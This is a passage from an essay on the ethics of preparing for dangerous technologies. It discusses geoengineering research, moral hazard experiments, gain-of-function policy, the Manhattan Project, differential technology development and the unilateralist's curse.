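Gardiner constructs a parallel to show that something is wrong with the form of the argument. In it, a family reasons that if countries don't cut emissions soon, climate change may plunge the world into chaos, and the family may have to choose between starving and fighting for its survival. Both are bad, but fighting is less bad, and the family won't be able to fight unless it starts preparing now. It concludes that it should arm itself, build a fortified camp in the wilderness, and take the children out of school to train them in combat. Gardiner thinks it plausible to call this an unacceptable evasion of moral responsibility.

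He is probably right, because the family's plan uses up nearly everything it has, including the children's education, for an uncertain emergency, and would protect the family at other people's expense. If the family instead stored two weeks of food and water and spent its weekends campaigning for emission cuts, it would be acting on the same forecast, but hardly anyone would accuse it of evasion. The parallel therefore counts against preparation that crowds out prevention or endangers other people, but not against more modest preparation.

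In cost, aerosol research is closer to the stored food than to the fortified camp. Clark, in *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering*, reports that funders worldwide allocated just over $100 million to the subject between 2008 and 2021, while the move to renewable energy will cost trillions of dollars a year. But Clark adds that funding would have to grow enormously for anyone to use the technology safely within 5 to 15 years, and the cost comparison leaves out the political effects of even a small programme.

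### Which objections hit which premise

Gregor Betz, a philosopher of science in Karlsruhe, took a different approach. Betz (2011), in *The case for climate engineering research*, set out the assumptions of the Arm the Future argument without endorsing or denying them, so that readers could tell which objections undermine it. Betz and Cacean (2012), in *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering*, did this for the whole controversy by drawing a map of its arguments. On their map, the main case for research rests on three claims:

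- It is desirable to have the technology ready.
- The side-effects of the research are negligible compared with having it ready.
- There is no better way to have it ready in time.

Gardiner's challenges can be placed on this map as follows.

| Objection | Step of the Arm the Future argument | Claim on Betz and Cacean's map |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted emergency may not be the relevant one | Step 4 | Readiness is desirable |
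| Research makes the emergency likelier | The unstated assumption behind steps 3 and 4 | Side-effects are negligible |
| Other preparations would help more | The move from step 8 to step 9 | Readiness is desirable |
| We owe more because the fault is ours | None; the conclusion asks too little | None |

The third row may be surprising because the map's claim about alternatives covers only other ways of getting the same technology ready, such as starting the research later. A reserve of solar panels is instead a reason to think that we might not need the technology.

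The map also shows how little the argument has to assume about the future. In the version that Betz and Cacean reconstruct, we *may* one day face a situation in which not using the technology could lead to catastrophe, the worst outcome of using it would be clearly less bad, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes. In such a situation, they reason, we should choose the option with the better worst case. If we may come to need a technology, it should be ready, unless weightier moral reasons count against having it.

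Saying that the emergency is unlikely therefore does not answer the argument. An opponent must show either that such a situation cannot arise or that the reasons against being ready for it outweigh the reasons in favor. One objection on the map is of the first, harder kind. It is that aerosols might make even the worst effects of climate change worse. If so, they could never be the option with the better worst case.

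This makes the argument hard to refute, but the same reasoning would require a society to prepare for almost any catastrophe, and no society can prepare for all of them. The cautious rule also counts against the research itself, because research might lead one country to use aerosols alone, with catastrophic results. People have to judge at least roughly how likely each danger is to decide between these two or rank them among all the others.

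The map includes another reason for research, which holds even for people who think that using aerosols would always be wrong. Research could reveal the dangers and so discourage a government from using the technology in haste. This reason does not depend on readiness being desirable, so most objections to using aerosols do not apply to it, though the worry about side-effects does.

### In defence of the lesser evil

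Steps 5 to 7 rely on the principle that we should choose the lesser evil. Svoboda (2012), in *Is Aerosol Geoengineering Ethically Preferable to Other Climate Change Strategies?*, defends a version of it. Svoboda rejects a stricter rule against doing anything that could harm someone, because it would forbid crossing the street, and one against doing anything that will harm someone, because it would forbid chemotherapy. Svoboda's principle applies only when every available strategy would do more harm than good. In that case we have a very strong reason to choose the one that does the least net harm, though something else, such as a grossly unfair distribution of the harm, might override that reason.

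Svoboda doubts that we are in this situation now and thinks we should probably be cutting emissions aggressively. He also points out that Gardiner's main objection concerns research, whereas his own claim is about what to do in an emergency. His defence therefore supports step 7 but does little to strengthen the move to step 9, although he thinks the possibility of an emergency gives us some reason to study aerosols.

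Gardiner's deeper worry about step 7 is that a choice can be right and still mar the life of the person who makes it. His example is the mother in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, who saves one child from the Nazis by giving up the other. If some emergencies force choices like hers, putting other people in such an emergency is an especially grave wrong.

Svoboda (2015), in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, considers whether such an emergency would be a true moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong. He thinks this view leaves people without guidance when they most need it, since it gives them no grounds for preferring a much less harmful option. He turns instead to Bernard Williams's idea of agent-regret. A careful driver who kills a child who runs into the road has done nothing wrong, but we would think badly of the driver for feeling no more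 regret than a bystander. Similarly, even if people were right to use aerosols, they ought to regret both the harm they cause and the failures that made using aerosols necessary.

Svoboda's answer is convincing as advice to the people who face the choice, but it does not excuse the people who put them in that position. Gardiner's claim about what the people responsible owe does not depend on whether true dilemmas exist.

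Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, also argues that if we must choose between catastrophic environmental harm and less harmful geoengineering, we ought to geoengineer. He adds that geoengineering researchers need not share the guilt for the emergency. They might campaign for better policies, foresee that they will not persuade enough people, and work on geoengineering as a backup. He quotes Preston's *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable* (2011), which starts from a strong presumption against geoengineering but suggests that it could be a serious attempt to make amends.

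Freiman also mentions a case by the philosopher Eric Mack that brings the two sides closer. A person who is about to freeze to death may break into an empty cabin, but must compensate the owner afterwards. By that standard, geoengineering could be permissible in an emergency, but those who benefited would have to compensate those it harmed. Gardiner asks for more than this, because he also wants the people who caused the emergency to pay.

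### Other people's conduct and one's own

Whether someone may use the forecast in steps 2 and 3 depends on who they are. Clark, a philosopher at Harvard, illustrates this with ten people building a dam against a flood. If five sit drinking coffee, the other five should work harder. If those five steal materials at night and break down finished sections, the others may do better to give up on the dam and prepare for the flood separately. The others have to plan around what those five will actually do.

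The saboteurs cannot reason in the same way. Clark says that a fossil-fuel executive cannot coherently plan on the assumption that fossil-fuel executives will keep acting wrongly, because "she is part of what makes that assumption true". Crooked Timber's *Justice for we but not for me* (2009) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's similar argument about a kidnapper. It may be prudent for a family to pay a ransom, and even to have a policy of paying, but the kidnapper can't cite this as a reason he deserves the money, since he could release the victim.

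Whether a forecast of AGI comes from an outsider or an AI executive therefore matters for preparation too. In the fireworks example, a town that trains first-aiders because a shop will sell powerful rockets is responding to something it doesn't control. The manufacturer can also help by training first-aiders, but it still has to explain why it is selling the rockets.

The town's duty to prepare is more straightforward. It is not neglecting a prior duty, so its preparations cannot substitute for one. Its forecast rests on evidence about other people, which it can check. It may still be able to lobby for a ban, and step 5 requires it to consider that, but nobody can tell it simply to stop.

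People should sometimes plan for their own failures. Someone who knows he tends to drink too much at parties is right to give his car keys to a friend beforehand. But suppose he keeps the keys and puts a first-aid kit in the car for anyone he might hit. The kit could save a life, and if he is certain to drive drunk, it is better that he has it. Still, nobody would think that packing it was all he owed other people on the road, because it only prepares for a crash that handing over the keys could have prevented.

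The most basic reason preparation cannot replace the duty to stop is that the society can still stop. This holds even for a consequentialist, who has to compare the results of all the available options, because a society that predicts it won't stop is still free to do so.

Preparation also usually leaves some of the harm. Aerosols would not stop the oceans from acidifying and could reduce rainfall in some regions. Betz and Cacean's chart of the arguments, *The Moral Controversy about Climate Engineering*, includes the claim that the worst case is better if countries cut emissions, whether or not anyone uses climate engineering. It also includes an argument by Benjamin Hale and William Grundy that polluting would be wrong even if someone could later neutralise all of its effects, because it disrespects the people it affects. This argument is more controversial, but the case for stopping pollution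 doesn't depend on it, because no one expects the effects to be neutralised perfectly.

In practice, "we" is rarely one person. A government that fails to cut its emissions does so by choice, but for a climate scientist who has spent twenty years arguing for cuts, that failure is other people's conduct, as Freiman's blameless researcher shows. A health minister who cannot change energy policy is right to prepare hospitals for heatwaves. The prime minister, who can change it, should both cut emissions and prepare the hospitals. Similarly, most countries have no company that develops the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, so their governments can treat the next model much as the town treats the rocket. A company that urges schools and hospitals to prepare for its own next model is in the manufacturer's position.

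One argument for climate engineering research does rest on a forecast about what others will do. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021) lists, as a point in favour of research, that it is practically impossible to ensure nobody ever uses the technology. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, several start-ups now say they are developing it. A country that never intends to use aerosols may still need to know how to detect them and how they would affect its rainfall. It can prepare in this way without having the technology ready for use.

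But others may act as they do because of what we have done. Svoboda imagines a small island state that uses aerosols to save its territory from rising seas. The island emitted very little, so it is not to blame for its emergency. Some people argue that rich countries should help such desperate nations by doing the research for them. Gardiner (2013), in *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, considers two readings of this argument and finds both inadequate. He adds that asking only whether the desperate would be justified obscures other important ethical questions. One is who made them desperate. A rich country with high emissions cannot treat the island's decision to spray as unrelated to those emissions.

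### Who owes the duty, and to whom

A state owes its duty to prepare primarily to the people who live under its authority. It taxes them and demands their obedience partly in return for protection, and it alone can do things such as order a quarantine or pay for a warning system that covers everyone. This duty does not depend on who causes the danger, so a state must prepare for a neighbour's reactor accident as well as its own. A state generally has a weaker duty to help foreigners where it can, but that duty becomes much stronger if its own policies, or companies it could regulate, cause the harm.

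A firm that creates a danger owes preparation to the people it exposes, whether or not they are customers. It profits from the risk, and it usually knows more about it than anyone else, so it can warn people earlier and more precisely. It also has a duty not to expose them to unreasonable danger in the first place. A firm that has refused to build the technology has only the duties of its ordinary role, just as a hospital must protect its patients from a threat whoever created it.

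The present generation owes something to future people because some protection takes decades to develop and, if step 8 is right, only people alive now can start early enough. For climate change, the duty also rests on fault. Gardiner notes that 10–15% of a typical emission of carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for ten thousand years, so each generation can enjoy the benefits of its emissions and pass much of the harm to later ones.

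A generation cannot itself decide or pay for anything, however, so in practice its duty falls on states and other institutions that last long enough to carry it out. Its members do not all bear the same share. Svoboda points out that the global poor are not obliged to cut emissions that they need to survive, and it would be just as odd to expect them to pay for preparation. A rich country owes help because it can afford to, and if its emissions are high, it also owes help because of its responsibility for the harm.

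Schelling's warning limits what the duty to future people can require. Nobody knows which tools will be useful in fifty years, so it is safer to leave future people things that will keep their value in many circumstances, such as basic climate science, working international institutions and money.

### How likely is likely enough?

A society can have a duty to prepare for a harm that is far from certain. The probability required is lower when the harm would be greater or preparation takes fewer resources. A bare possibility is not enough, because a society would then have to prepare for every conceivable harm.

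Governments already accept a duty to prepare for pandemics. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19 followed in 2020. Five pandemics in a little over a century is roughly a 5% chance each year, so a government with a four-year term has a little under a one-in-five chance of facing the start of a pandemic. Most governments will leave office without seeing one begin, but a government that kept no plan would still have neglected its duty.

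A minister who said that another pandemic was inevitable would almost certainly be right in the long run, but the claim would not help much in deciding what to buy. If a stock of masks lasts five years, the decision depends on the chance of a pandemic in that time, which is about 23% on the same rough figures. Someone could accept that estimate without having an opinion about whether pandemics are inevitable.

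Civil defence illustrates the same point for a danger that people create deliberately. From the 1960s Swiss law required shelters in new buildings, in case of a nuclear war between other countries. The Swiss did not have to believe that such a war was inevitable to prepare for it, and it never came. Switzerland had little influence over whether the superpowers fought, so its shelters were a clear example of preparing for others' conduct. An American or Soviet official who proposed shelters in place of arms control talks would have been in a different position, because his own government helped determine whether there would be a war.

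The likelihood of one's own failure works differently from both. Suppose a government estimates a 60% chance that it will miss its own emissions target. That is easily high enough to oblige it to build sea walls and set aside money for people abroad whom its emissions will harm. But the government also controls much of that likelihood. If ministers could halve it by passing a carbon tax, the 60% chance is a reason to pass the tax, and having finished the sea walls would not be a good reason to vote against it.

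## What preparation involves and how it can backfire

The preparatory argument relies on the premise that preparing would not do more harm than it prevents. How safe that premise is depends on the kind of preparation. For example, building sea walls and researching aerosols are both ways to prepare for a hotter climate, but only the aerosol research could tempt someone to do something reckless.

### Four kinds of preparation

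Protective technology is any tool that reduces the harm a dangerous technology does. For instance, a powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, the codes that keep messages and bank payments private. Sandberg reports that the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to put quantum-safe encryption in place before such computers arrive.

Institutions and plans establish in advance who will act in an emergency, and how. The United Kingdom's 2023 Biological Security Strategy sets out how the government plans to understand, detect, prevent and respond to biological risks. In a review summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, the Council on Strategic Risks, a research institute, called the strategy an important step but said it needed "sustained attention on implementation".

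General resilience is the ability to cope with many kinds of shock. A hospital with its own generator can keep its operating theatres lit when a storm or a cyberattack cuts the power, and its managers don't have to predict which will happen.

Aerosol research is anticipatory development because it involves work on the risky technology itself. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended spending $100–200 million over five years on solar geoengineering research (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022, *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*).

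| Kind of preparation | Example | What planners must foresee | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective technology | Quantum-safe encryption | The particular threat | People feel safer and take more risks |
| Institutions and plans | The UK's biological strategy | The type of emergency | The plan stays on paper |
| General resilience | A hospital generator | Very little | Money spread over many dangers does little about the worst |
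| Anticipatory development | Aerosol research | The technology and the situation in which people would need it | It brings the danger closer |

One project can combine two kinds of preparation. A laboratory that makes a virus more infectious in order to design vaccines is doing anticipatory development to create a protective technology, which is partly why people disagree about such work.

### Differential technology development

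In practice, a government or charity that adopts differential technology development, so that protection arrives before the danger, would go through these steps:

1. Identify a technology that could do serious harm, and how it would do it.
2. Find another technology that would reduce that harm.
3. Check whether money or rules can change when either one arrives.
4. Speed up the protective technology and, where possible, slow down the dangerous one.
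5. Repeat the assessment as both develop.

Sandberg divides the technologies worth speeding up into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. Examples are carbon capture at fossil fuel power stations and the coded locks fitted to American nuclear weapons from the 1960s. The locks also show how a safety technology can fail. The armed forces resented them and were slow to install them, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that it is better to build safety in from the start than to add it later.

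A defensive technology reduces the damage a dangerous technology can do without changing the dangerous technology itself. Quantum-safe encryption is a clear example because it protects data without altering the quantum computer. Sandberg also puts seat belts and airbags in this group, though one could just as easily call them modifications of the car.

A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. Biologists have proposed vaccines that use a live virus to spread by themselves through wild animals. Sandberg suggests that a delivery method without a virus could protect the animals more safely.

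The policy works only if people can change when technologies arrive. The Manhattan Project and the Moon landings came perhaps a decade or more early, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more useful precedent. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes a little over ten doublings, or about 1,300 times the original total. Governments that bought panels while they were expensive therefore helped make them cheap sooner. In a 2022 paper, Sandberg and four co-authors add that the approach can still help late in a harmful technology's spread.

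Protective work has another advantage, related to what Sandberg and others call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful project is worthwhile. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. The same arithmetic helps protective work. If ten funders each have only a 30% chance of seeing the value of a vaccine project, the chance that at least one pays for it is 97%. One funder's money may not be enough, but the project doesn't need support from all ten.

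Screening mail-order DNA shows how much a protective technology depends on institutions. Laboratories can order custom DNA online, and so could someone who wanted to make a pathogen. Most screening has compared each order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and Sandberg argued for research into methods that go beyond such lists. A US standard due to take effect on 13 October 2026 requires companies to detect sequences whose function makes them dangerous. But eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet issued its promised guidance on how to comply.

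### Telling protection from danger

The policy assumes that people can tell in advance which technologies are protective, but they have a poor record of doing so. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, so he published it. American engineers later used a translation in designing the stealth bomber.

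The quantum researcher Michael Nielsen (2024) extends this objection in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, pointing out that well-informed people often call a technology "obviously" defensive or "obviously" offensive and disagree about which. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Vaccines are usually protective, but an army that had vaccinated its own soldiers could more safely release the disease. Some people see geoengineering as a remedy, but Bostrom (2019) gave some forms of it as an example of what not to develop, because they might let individuals alter the climate on their own.

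Bostrom's earlier judgements illustrate the problem. When he introduced the idea in 2002, he listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting because it could reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders whether such judgements just reflect whichever danger people are discussing at the time.

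Sandberg accepts that nobody can always make the judgement, but thinks it is easier when the danger lies in the technology's defining feature, as with a bomb that releases nuclear rather than chemical energy. He thinks it is also easier when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, so that people can watch what happens. Nielsen agrees that some cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials. They disagree mostly about general-purpose technologies, such as AI, which have many indirect effects. Sandberg himself lists these as poor candidates. Nielsen recommends that independent people with different outlooks regularly reassess each line of work, which is sensible but makes the policy slower and more expensive.

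### Moral hazard

Even a technology that clearly protects people can weaken efforts to prevent the harm, just as a family with good fire insurance may put off mending the wiring. Gardiner worried that research on climate engineering would make politicians cut emissions less, and since 2015 researchers have tested whether the public responds this way.

In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz gave 658 people in Germany €10 each. They could keep the money or spend some of it on carbon offsets, at €1 per 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Everyone first read about climate change. One group also read about aerosol injection and its risks, and another read more about future warming, to check that any effect did not come simply from the extra reading itself.

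The aerosol group bought the most offsets, an average of 4.59, against 4.00 in the basic group and 4.22 in the group with extra climate text. If aerosols made people complacent, it should have bought the fewest. These differences were not statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for attitudes, education and other factors, the aerosol group bought about 0.8 more offsets than the basic group, a significant difference (p = 0.011). The adjusted figure deserves some caution, because participants reported several of those attitudes after reading the texts, which may have changed them. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished, mostly for going too fast to have read carefully. The safest reading is that there was no sign of complacency and some hint of the opposite.

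In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) ran a larger test with 2,284 Americans and registered their analysis in advance. To hide the purpose, they had everyone read about abortion and gene editing, along with either solar geoengineering, ordinary emission cuts or racism. Participants could then give up to 30 pence they had earned to one of three charities, only one of which worked on climate change. The climate charity received donations from 15.4% of the geoengineering group, 14.3% of the emission cuts group and 14.8% of the racism group. Support for a carbon tax was slightly lower in the geoengineering group (3.71 on a five-point scale, against 3.81 and 3.80), but not significantly.

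Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also calculated that they could rule out a change in donations of five percentage points or more. But only about 15% of people gave to the climate charity, so the test could have missed a four-point fall, which would have been more than a quarter of donors.

Other results depend on how writers describe the technology. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo report that in an American experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, by an amount that varied with the description. Merk and Wagner ran three experiments on an American environmental group's Facebook page, each with roughly 90,000 to 170,000 observations, and found little effect except with extreme messages.

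Reading about a technology only weakly imitates having it. Cherry and colleagues came closer by having 120 students play a game for money in groups of three. In each round, every player had 100 units and could spend some on mitigation, which reduced the whole group's losses. In half the sessions, players could also use a free but imperfect form of geoengineering from the sixth round on, and the highest level any player chose applied to everyone. Players with this option spent an average of 41 units on mitigation, while those without it spent 33.

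Groups used about 25% more geoengineering than was best for them, usually because of the player who wanted the most. More mitigation would have reduced the need for geoengineering, so the players may have been trying to protect themselves from each other. If so, the option of geoengineering helped because players feared that others would overuse it.

A later experiment by three of the same researchers (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2026) supports this explanation but is less reassuring. It varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Having the option generally increased mitigation, but mitigation fell significantly as the technology's effectiveness and certainty rose. Players who stood to gain the most tended to cut back on mitigation. Research is supposed to make a technology more effective and its effects more certain, so moral hazard could be absent when a research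 programme starts and appear when it succeeds.

The experiments also study ordinary people, who do not set emissions policy. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025) reported that a short, even-handed text had not weakened Americans' support for emission cuts. The political scientist Olaf Corry replied that it was "a huge leap" to conclude that moral hazard should not discourage research. He doubted that public opinion is the main influence on whether governments cut emissions. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* predicts that vested interests will exploit the technology as another reason to do too little. The experiments do not test that prediction, because their participants, such as students in laboratory games, have no such interests to protect.

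### Dangerous knowledge

Preparation can also produce information that helps cause the harm it is meant to guard against. Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. Biologists faced it in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin showed that altered forms of H5N1 bird flu could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but by then it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

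The researchers saw their work as preparation. If bird flu could spread between people, governments had reason to take it seriously, and health officials could look for similar changes in wild viruses and test vaccines in time. Critics answered that an altered virus could escape or someone could copy it. They also doubted the benefits because officials collect too few samples from birds to give much warning, and the virus might adapt to people by a different route. In December 2011 a US government advisory board urged the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. It reversed its advice the following March after seeing revised papers, and both teams published in 2012.

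Much of the dispute is about how likely an accident is. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, or at least one pandemic per 10,000 laboratory-years. Fouchier replied that the estimate ignored his laboratory's particular precautions, and put the risk at less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on past infections in high-security laboratories, while Fouchier multiplied the effects of several safeguards. Fouchier was right to count the safeguards, but his method gives far too low a number if one mistake can defeat several of them at once.

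The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. In May 2025 an executive order called for tighter control. This led to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, which states that research whose risks outweigh its benefits should not go ahead "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Announcing the policy in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a biological agent new and harmful abilities.

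According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), the rule bars federal funding for research that aims for, achieves or has a substantial risk of producing certain outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making an agent spread more easily and weakening vaccine protection. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of named pathogens, but this one can apply to any biological agent. Research that only might fall under the ban can still be funded after the institution, the funding agency and an independent body have reviewed it. Institutions that break the rule can lose federal support for up to five years.

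The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such research, reads the policy as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he also welcomes the policy's ban on recreating the 1918 pandemic flu virus. Work done entirely on a computer is still allowed unless it involves people or institutions that the government has designated as a concern.

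According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the rules' vague wording will confuse researchers about what the government will fund. Vague rules could also discourage protective work, because making a vaccine that lasts may require studying how a virus escapes it.

The larger gap is privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that no overarching federal law governed laboratory safety and that federal policy generally did not cover this research, apart from rules on handling certain listed agents. The new policy has not closed the gap, and according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), it states that stopping all such work requires further legislation. Congress's limit on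 federal funding for embryo research left private funders free to continue, and the new policy could have the same weakness.

Governments can prepare without this research. Sandberg would fund vaccines that work against a whole class of viruses, and work on building deliberate weak points into any virus that laboratories modify. A universal flu vaccine would help against a virus nobody had predicted, and its developers would not have to publish a way to make flu more contagious. But officials could not use it to identify which wild viruses to worry about, so the case for the ferret experiments depends on how much that information is worth.

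### Rotblat and the German bomb

Preparing for a dangerous technology can also create the danger. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had moved to Britain, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He hated the idea of an atomic bomb but saw building one as preparation, because he feared that Germany would build its own and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it.

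The fear was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and the German army was sponsoring research on it within a year. In 1942, however, German officials decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. Allied intelligence did not find convincing evidence of how little the Germans had achieved until late 1944. When James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, told Rotblat that the Germans had given up, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain that December.

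The project went on. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. Rotblat later wrote that many of his colleagues had stayed because they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, say at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

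The Allies may still have been right to start, since a German bomb was a serious possibility given what they knew in 1941. But the project had no provision for stopping if that possibility disappeared, and by late 1944 it had factories, a huge workforce and a new enemy to justify it. Rotblat's own rule was to leave if the German threat disappeared. His departure had little influence because he agreed to keep his reasons to himself, and his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

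Some advocates of geoengineering research now describe it in similar terms. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* summarises a report from the American Council for Capital Formation, led by a former climate adviser to President Trump, which urges the United States to take a leading role in case adversaries such as China advance first. The Planetary Security Initiative's *Reframing the Conversation on Climate Intervention and Security* (2026) reports that Erin Sikorsky and Shuchi Talati warned against discussing the technology mainly as geopolitical rivalry. A discouraging result can end research meant to find out whether aerosols are too dangerous to use, but research meant to stay ahead of China would continue despite such a result until China stopped.

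### When preparing does more harm than good

Preparation can be worthwhile even if it makes a dangerous technology somewhat more likely to arrive. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of arriving and would do 100 units of harm to an unprepared society or 60 to a prepared one, and preparing costs the equivalent of 5 units. The expected harm is 50 without preparation. With preparation, the expected harm plus the cost of preparing is 35 if the chance of arrival stays at 50%, and it reaches 50 if preparation raises that chance to 75%.

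If preparing also makes the technology more likely to arrive, the advantage shrinks. At a 75% chance of arrival, the prepared society expects 45 units of harm plus the 5-unit cost of preparing, which equals the 50 units it would have expected by doing nothing. Above 75%, preparing leaves the society worse off than doing nothing.

| Chance of arrival without preparation | Expected harm, unprepared | Expected harm and cost, prepared (same chance) | Chance of arrival above which preparing does net harm |
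|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 11 | Preparing is already worse |
| 20% | 20 | 17 | 25% |
| 50% | 50 | 35 | 75% |
| 65% | 65 | 44 | 100% |
| 90% | 90 | 59 | None |

If a technology has a 20% chance of arriving, preparation that raises the chance by just over five percentage points does net harm. But if the chance is already 65% or more, no increase can cancel the benefit of preparing. Someone who thinks the technology is inevitable will therefore see no danger in preparation that makes it more likely. If the true chance is 20%, that person could support a programme that leaves everyone worse off and never notice the mistake, because the technology's arrival would seem to confirm the forecast.

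Moral hazard affects the calculation differently, by increasing the harm a prepared society suffers. If the technology has a 50% chance of arriving, preparing remains worthwhile until that harm rises from 60 to 90, so complacency would have to undo three quarters of the protection. The table also leaves out timing. If research brings the technology forward by ten years, it may arrive before the protection is ready, and the figure of 60 would be too low.

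### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Such a model is as useful for breaking into systems as for repairing them. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave early access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools, an example of differential technology development on a scale of months.

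Anthropic reported that the defenders had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used that flaw to crash a computer remotely. A single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Someone also has to check each reported flaw, write a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing else. When the programme began, software maintainers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Attackers can also compare the software before and after a repair to find the flaw, then target people who have not yet updated. To give defenders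 this tool, Anthropic first had to build a model that was very good at attacking software.

The benefit of a head start depends largely on how fast maintainers can repair flaws. Suppose the model finds 1,000 flaws, maintainers can repair 20 a week, and attackers get a similar model after 26 weeks. By then, maintainers have repaired 520 flaws and 480 remain open. If the model had found 2,000 flaws, they would still have repaired only 520. If they could repair 40 a week, they would have repaired all of the original 1,000 in 25 weeks. On these figures, extra money for repairs would do more good than extra money for searching, but the programme set aside 25 times as much in credits as in donations. The comparison is rough, because organisations can also use credits to have the model write and test repairs.

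## When voluntary restraint holds and when it breaks

The defenders in Project Glasswing had a head start only because Anthropic chose to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic could not make that choice for other developers, so if a rival had released an equally capable model a week later, the head start would have ended.

### Why restraint is fragile

When several developers hold back, one that goes ahead has the market or the weapon to itself, so restraint by some makes going ahead more attractive to the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-developer game, a developer gains a point by breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

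Developers also find it hard to check on each other. Suppose a developer gains 1 point by cheating, and inspectors fine any cheater they catch 3 points. Cheating is still worthwhile if the chance of being caught is less than one in three. If inspectors catch only one cheater in ten, the fine has to exceed 10 points to deter cheating. A voluntary agreement has no fine, so it relies on the harm cheating does to a developer's reputation.

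Restraint can fail even among honest people who want only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several groups that could each carry out a project affecting everyone. Each group estimates the project's value with some random error. If the project is harmful, a group goes ahead only if it overestimates the value enough to think the project beneficial. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake.

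If each of N independent groups has a chance p of wrongly judging the project safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For ten groups with a 5% chance each, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Groups able to go ahead | Chance that at least one wrongly judges the project safe | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | n/a |
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
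| 50 | 92% | 72% |

The last column shows the risk if a group may go ahead only when a second group independently agrees. With ten groups, this rule cuts the risk from 40% to 9%. With fifty groups it helps much less, and a majority vote would be safer. The chance that six or more of ten groups would make the same mistake is about three in a million.

These figures assume independent errors. If all ten groups rely on the same flawed study, they are right or wrong together, so the risk is 5%. But if they are wrong, all ten go ahead at once.

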